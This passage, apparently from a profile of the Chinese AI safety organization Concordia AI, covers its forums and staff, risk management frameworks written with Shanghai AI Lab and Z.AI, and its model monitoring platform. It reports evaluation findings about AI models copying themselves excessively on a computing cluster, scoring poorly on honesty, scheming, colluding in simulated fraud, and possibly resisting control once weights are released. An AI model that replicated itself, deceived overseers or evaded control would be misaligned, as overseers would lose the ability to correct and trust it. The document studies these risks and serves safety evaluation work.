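Concordia AI held a forum in Beijing in June 2023 and chaired a session on frontier AI at a conference in Hong Kong that December. The thirteen guests included Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, and Tse moderated the session's two panels. According to Concordia AI, it ended the session by releasing a draft report in Chinese on best practices for frontier AI safety, which it had written with two Tsinghua institutes and a research center at Shanghai AI Lab. More than a year later, it produced a risk management framework with the same lab.

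At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, five members of staff shared the moderating. They included Fang Liang, who led the organization's governance work at a senior level. Concordia AI's account gives their titles at the time:

| Discussion | Moderator | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Yawen Duan | Technical program manager |
| Safety testing | Brian Tse | Chief executive |
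| National approaches to governance | Fang Liang | Senior governance lead |
| US-China relations | Jason Zhou | Senior research manager |
| International cooperation | Kwan Yee Ng | Senior program manager |

On Ng's panel, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued for "safety in parallel" instead of "safety by agreement". He thought that American and Chinese leaders might find it too difficult to reach an agreement soon, and that experts from the two countries should begin by comparing good practice. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Robert Trager of Oxford put more emphasis on the UN, and Zeng wanted it to create a central AI office. Zhou's guests, Carnegie's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, acknowledged that their countries may have had different expectations for the official dialogue on AI.

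Concordia AI returned to the conference with its own forum in 2025. It also co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centers. Participants could not attribute remarks made at the workshop to one another. By Concordia AI's count, the conference had 16 forums on AI safety and governance that year, up from 15 in 2024. Concordia AI's 2026 forum, whose speakers included Bengio and Xue, expanded to cover AI agents, open-weight models and AI systems that improve themselves.

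## Yawen Duan and the technical safety staff

Yawen Duan led Concordia AI's work on the risk management framework it published with Shanghai AI Lab in July 2025. He has an MPhil in machine learning and machine intelligence from Cambridge. He was a technical program manager at Concordia AI in 2024 and later became its AI safety research manager. By 2026 he had moved to the Safe AI Forum, which works on international coordination on AI safety, and was studying for a doctorate at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute's *Yawen Duan* and a similar short biography from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, cover most of this career, but neither gives the date of his move.

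Duan has also published research outside Concordia AI. FAR.AI's page on him, *Yawen Duan*, lists a January 2023 paper about weaknesses in a superhuman Go program and a February 2025 paper about how fragile the safeguards in leading AI models are. He was probably still at Concordia AI when the second paper came out, but it was part of FAR.AI's research program.

Duan, Ng and Tse all co-wrote *AI Alignment*, a long survey from October 2023 led by researchers at Peking University. The survey groups the aims of alignment under robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It also separates training a system to behave well from checking afterwards whether it does, and treats governance as part of the checking. The survey has more than 20 authors, so it is hard to tell what the three from Concordia AI contributed.

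### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

The framework's central idea came from Shanghai AI Lab. At the 2024 World AI Conference, the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability. That December, the lab's researchers explained how warning thresholds could work in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). Developers would need to do only basic testing on models below a "yellow line" but would apply stricter checks to models above it. The researchers meant this to complement existing company policies such as Anthropic's.

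MATS credits Duan with leading the whole framework. The Future of Life Institute says he led "work on" it with the lab, which fits better with the lab's earlier role.

The framework is a guide for companies that develop general-purpose models. To set the thresholds, a developer considers where a model will operate, who or what could cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could lead to one. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), one red line for biological risks is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. Developers would test for this with existing benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory skills.

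The process has six stages. Self-replication, in which an AI agent copies itself onto other machines without human supervision, is a useful example because the researchers proposed a numerical threshold for it.

| Stage | What the developer does | Example: self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Finds and describes possible harms | Describes how an agent could deploy a working copy of itself |
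| Thresholds | Sets red and yellow lines | Red: unauthorized copying that causes critical disruption to digital infrastructure. Yellow: a safety score below 0.4 |
| Analysis | Tests for warning signs before development, before release and afterwards | Runs the agent on a simulated computing cluster |
| Evaluation | Places the model in a green, yellow or red zone | Puts a model that scores below 0.4 in the yellow zone |
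| Mitigation | Reduces the risk until it is acceptable | Strengthens safeguards and controls deployment |
| Governance | Assigns responsibility and keeps the process under review | Has a risk committee or review board oversee the decision |

A developer can deploy a green-zone model routinely and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs the stronger measures in the table, and a red-zone model should not proceed until the developer has reduced the risk. The example's last two stages apply the framework's general rules because the published work on self-replication is mostly about testing.

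### Tests of 18 models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the companion technical report, covers 18 models, 13 of them open-weight, from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The researchers finished testing on July 10, 2025, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones they tested.

| Risk area | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offense | No model crossed the yellow line |
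| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some yellow |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | The researchers could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

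Collusion has no zone because it depends on how several agents interact, not just on what one model can do. To study it, the researchers simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 malicious agents that could choose whether to cooperate in fraud. Safety scores for collusion, cyber offense and persuasion gradually fell in newer models.

The researchers reported that no model had crossed a red line, but for self-replication, at least, their tests could not have shown that one had. They wrote that assessing that red line was beyond current sandboxed benchmarks and would require much larger simulations and the judgment of infrastructure and security experts.

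In the self-replication test, an agent looked after an overloaded service on a computing cluster. The researchers recorded whether it copied itself and whether it made more copies than the task required. Larger models in the same family replicated more often. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 replicated in none of the trials at 7 billion parameters, 40% at 32 billion and 100% at 72 billion. The largest version made too many copies every time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed the task and never made too many. The researchers took this as a sign that good safety training can keep a capable model from behaving dangerously.

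That conclusion may be right, but the comparison is not quite fair. A proprietary model that runs on its developer's servers does not have to copy its own parameters, so it had fewer steps, as the researchers acknowledged. An agent that makes too many copies of a busy service may also just be managing resources badly. The extra copies are still a problem for whoever runs the cluster, but they are weak evidence that the agent would try to escape human control.

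The summary also conflicts with the detailed results. According to the summary, the yellow-zone models for self-replication were certain reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But Qwen-2.5-72b, which scored below the 0.4 threshold, is not a reasoning model. Reasoning even seemed to reduce excess copying in the newer Qwen-3 family, where the 32-billion-parameter model made excess copies in 80% of trials with reasoning and 100% without it. The researchers also chose the 0.4 threshold based on these same tests, rather than setting it in advance.

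Concordia AI said that its technical staff contributed to the report. The author list (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) appears under Shanghai AI Lab's name and includes Duan. It is alphabetical, so his position does not indicate how much he contributed. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), lists 21 authors, all from the lab, and Duan is not among them. The lab may have continued this testing largely by itself while Concordia AI concentrated on a separate monitoring project.

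### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a Capability Score measures what a model can do, and a Safety Score measures protections such as refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to bypass safeguards. The Risk Index combines the two scores and is highest for capable models with weak protections.

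The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. As *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarizes it, the highest Risk Index reached by any model had risen over the previous year in all four areas:

- 50% for loss of control
- 38% for biological risks
- 31% for cyber offense
- 17% for chemical risks

These figures track the riskiest models and are a poor guide to typical ones. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, the indices for cyber, biological and chemical risks rose and then fell. The biological risk index rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models, and the loss-of-control index rose sharply for xAI's Grok. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe.

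Concordia AI's staff found a particularly wide gap between capability and safety in biology. Four models did better than human experts at finding problems in laboratory protocols. On one test of safeguards, 40% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests, but on another only 15% did. A model's Safety Score can therefore depend heavily on which tests the staff include.

Loss of control is harder to test, and the platform uses honesty as one early-warning indicator. Only four models scored above 80 on the honesty benchmark, and 30% of models scored below 50. A dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions, which would make it harder to supervise. But a model could score well and still be hard to control for other reasons.

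The platform also shows how quickly the technical report's results could go out of date. In July 2025, the researchers found no model past the yellow line for cyber offense, but the best score on one benchmark of hacking challenges rose from 25 to 40 in about a year.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published on May 29, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, and on August 12 it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This increase is much larger than the one in the first report. Changes to the tests or the scale in version 2.0 could account for some of it, so comparing the two sets of figures directly is risky.

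### Models that a developer cannot recall

Concordia AI's posts about the platform are unsigned, but its next framework lists the contributors. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 with the Chinese developer Z.AI (Zhipu AI), adapts the same six stages to open-weight models. The contributors from Concordia AI were Brian Tse, Oskar Galeev, Weibing Wang, Yuan Cheng and Liang Fang. Fang, also written Fang Liang, was the organization's senior governance lead in 2024. Those from Z.AI were Wenbin Qiao, Xiaochen Wang and Chen Zhang. The list does not include job titles or show how the contributors divided the work. Ng and Gabriel Wagner gave feedback. Wagner had published his own analysis of open-weight models that September.

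Concordia AI published a Chinese-language report on the responsible open-sourcing of foundation models in April 2024. Tse and colleagues cite it when they say that openness lets developers build applications on an existing model with less money, time and computing power. They also value openness because outside researchers can inspect the models and check what developers claim about them.

The open-weight framework is a companion to version 2.0 of the general framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released in July 2026. Under version 2.0, developers manage a yellow-zone model partly by checking who their users are, restricting its inputs and outputs, and overseeing how customers deploy it. They lose these controls when they release the weights. If they later find a flaw, they can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

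Developers therefore have to be more cautious before release. Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open models and tests of what a well-resourced group could get a model to do after modifying it. Most people could not make such changes themselves, but once a skilled group has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, anyone can download it.

The zones also mean something different for these models:

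- Green: the developer can release the weights in full if the risk is acceptable even for versions that others have modified.
- Yellow: the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, for example to vetted researchers first.
- Red: the developer suspends the release. If the danger only becomes clear later, the response has to come from others, including the platforms that host the model.

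Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable defenses available, because later modification cannot bring back a capability the model never learned. The defense is incomplete, since a user can still give the model the missing information, and researchers do not yet know exactly which training material produces which capabilities.

Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing a new model with what is already available, because a release adds little risk if people can already get the same dangerous capability cheaply elsewhere. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the previous developer's release. Tse and colleagues recognize that small increases in risk can add up, and they want developers to review the overall trend periodically.

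The framework adds a fourth factor, societal resilience, to the three used for setting thresholds. It covers defenses such as cybersecurity and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. A model crosses the threshold when the risk it creates exceeds what a society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in one country but not in another. This is an awkward basis for deciding whether to release a model openly, because people in both countries can download it. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" without giving numbers, which leaves developers a lot of room to reach the answer they prefer.

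They do not examine whether open release makes loss of control worse, because they found no substantial evidence that it does. They plan to add the subject if such evidence appears. The omission is still debatable, because if a model turned out to resist human control, a company could shut down the copies on its own servers but not those that other people had downloaded.

### Writing standards with developers

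Concordia AI's technical staff evaluate models and work with some developers to write safety standards. This collaboration can make the standards more practical, since developers know what they can test and which safeguards would make a model unusable. Developers may also be more willing to follow rules they helped write.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that leaders at Z.AI and several Western companies had spoken more explicitly about existential risks, but this had not yet led to quantitative safety plans or credible internal monitoring. A framework with defined stages and zones gives Z.AI something more specific to carry out and outsiders a way to check whether it has. Publishing the framework does not guarantee that Z.AI will follow it. Elmgren and colleagues found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul pledge.

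The loss of independence is clearest in the open-weight framework's example of a staged release. Tse and colleagues chose GLM-5.3, a model made by their co-author Z.AI, and relied on Z.AI's own statement about it. Z.AI said that vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then gained access, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This may all be accurate, but Concordia AI created its monitoring platform partly because developers' assessments of their own models lack independent verification.

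The work with Shanghai AI Lab has a similar problem. The lab announced its own reasoning model, SafeWork-R1, at the conference where it released the first framework. But the technical report's 18 models include none of the lab's, so readers cannot tell how its models would have scored under its own rules.

Concordia AI's consulting income gives it another reason to avoid offending developers. The organization is not unusual in this respect, since the Future of Life Institute found that outside reviews of AI companies were generally far from independent. The first monitoring report gave two American model families the most favorable results and highlighted the sharp rise in biological risk from Tencent's models. This is some evidence that Concordia AI is independent of Chinese industry as a whole, but not that it is independent of the particular developers with which it writes standards.

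The platform uses several public benchmarks, so other researchers can repeat many of the tests. To judge the Risk Index properly, they would also need to know how Concordia AI selects and weights the tests, and which of the 15 developers are its clients or partners.
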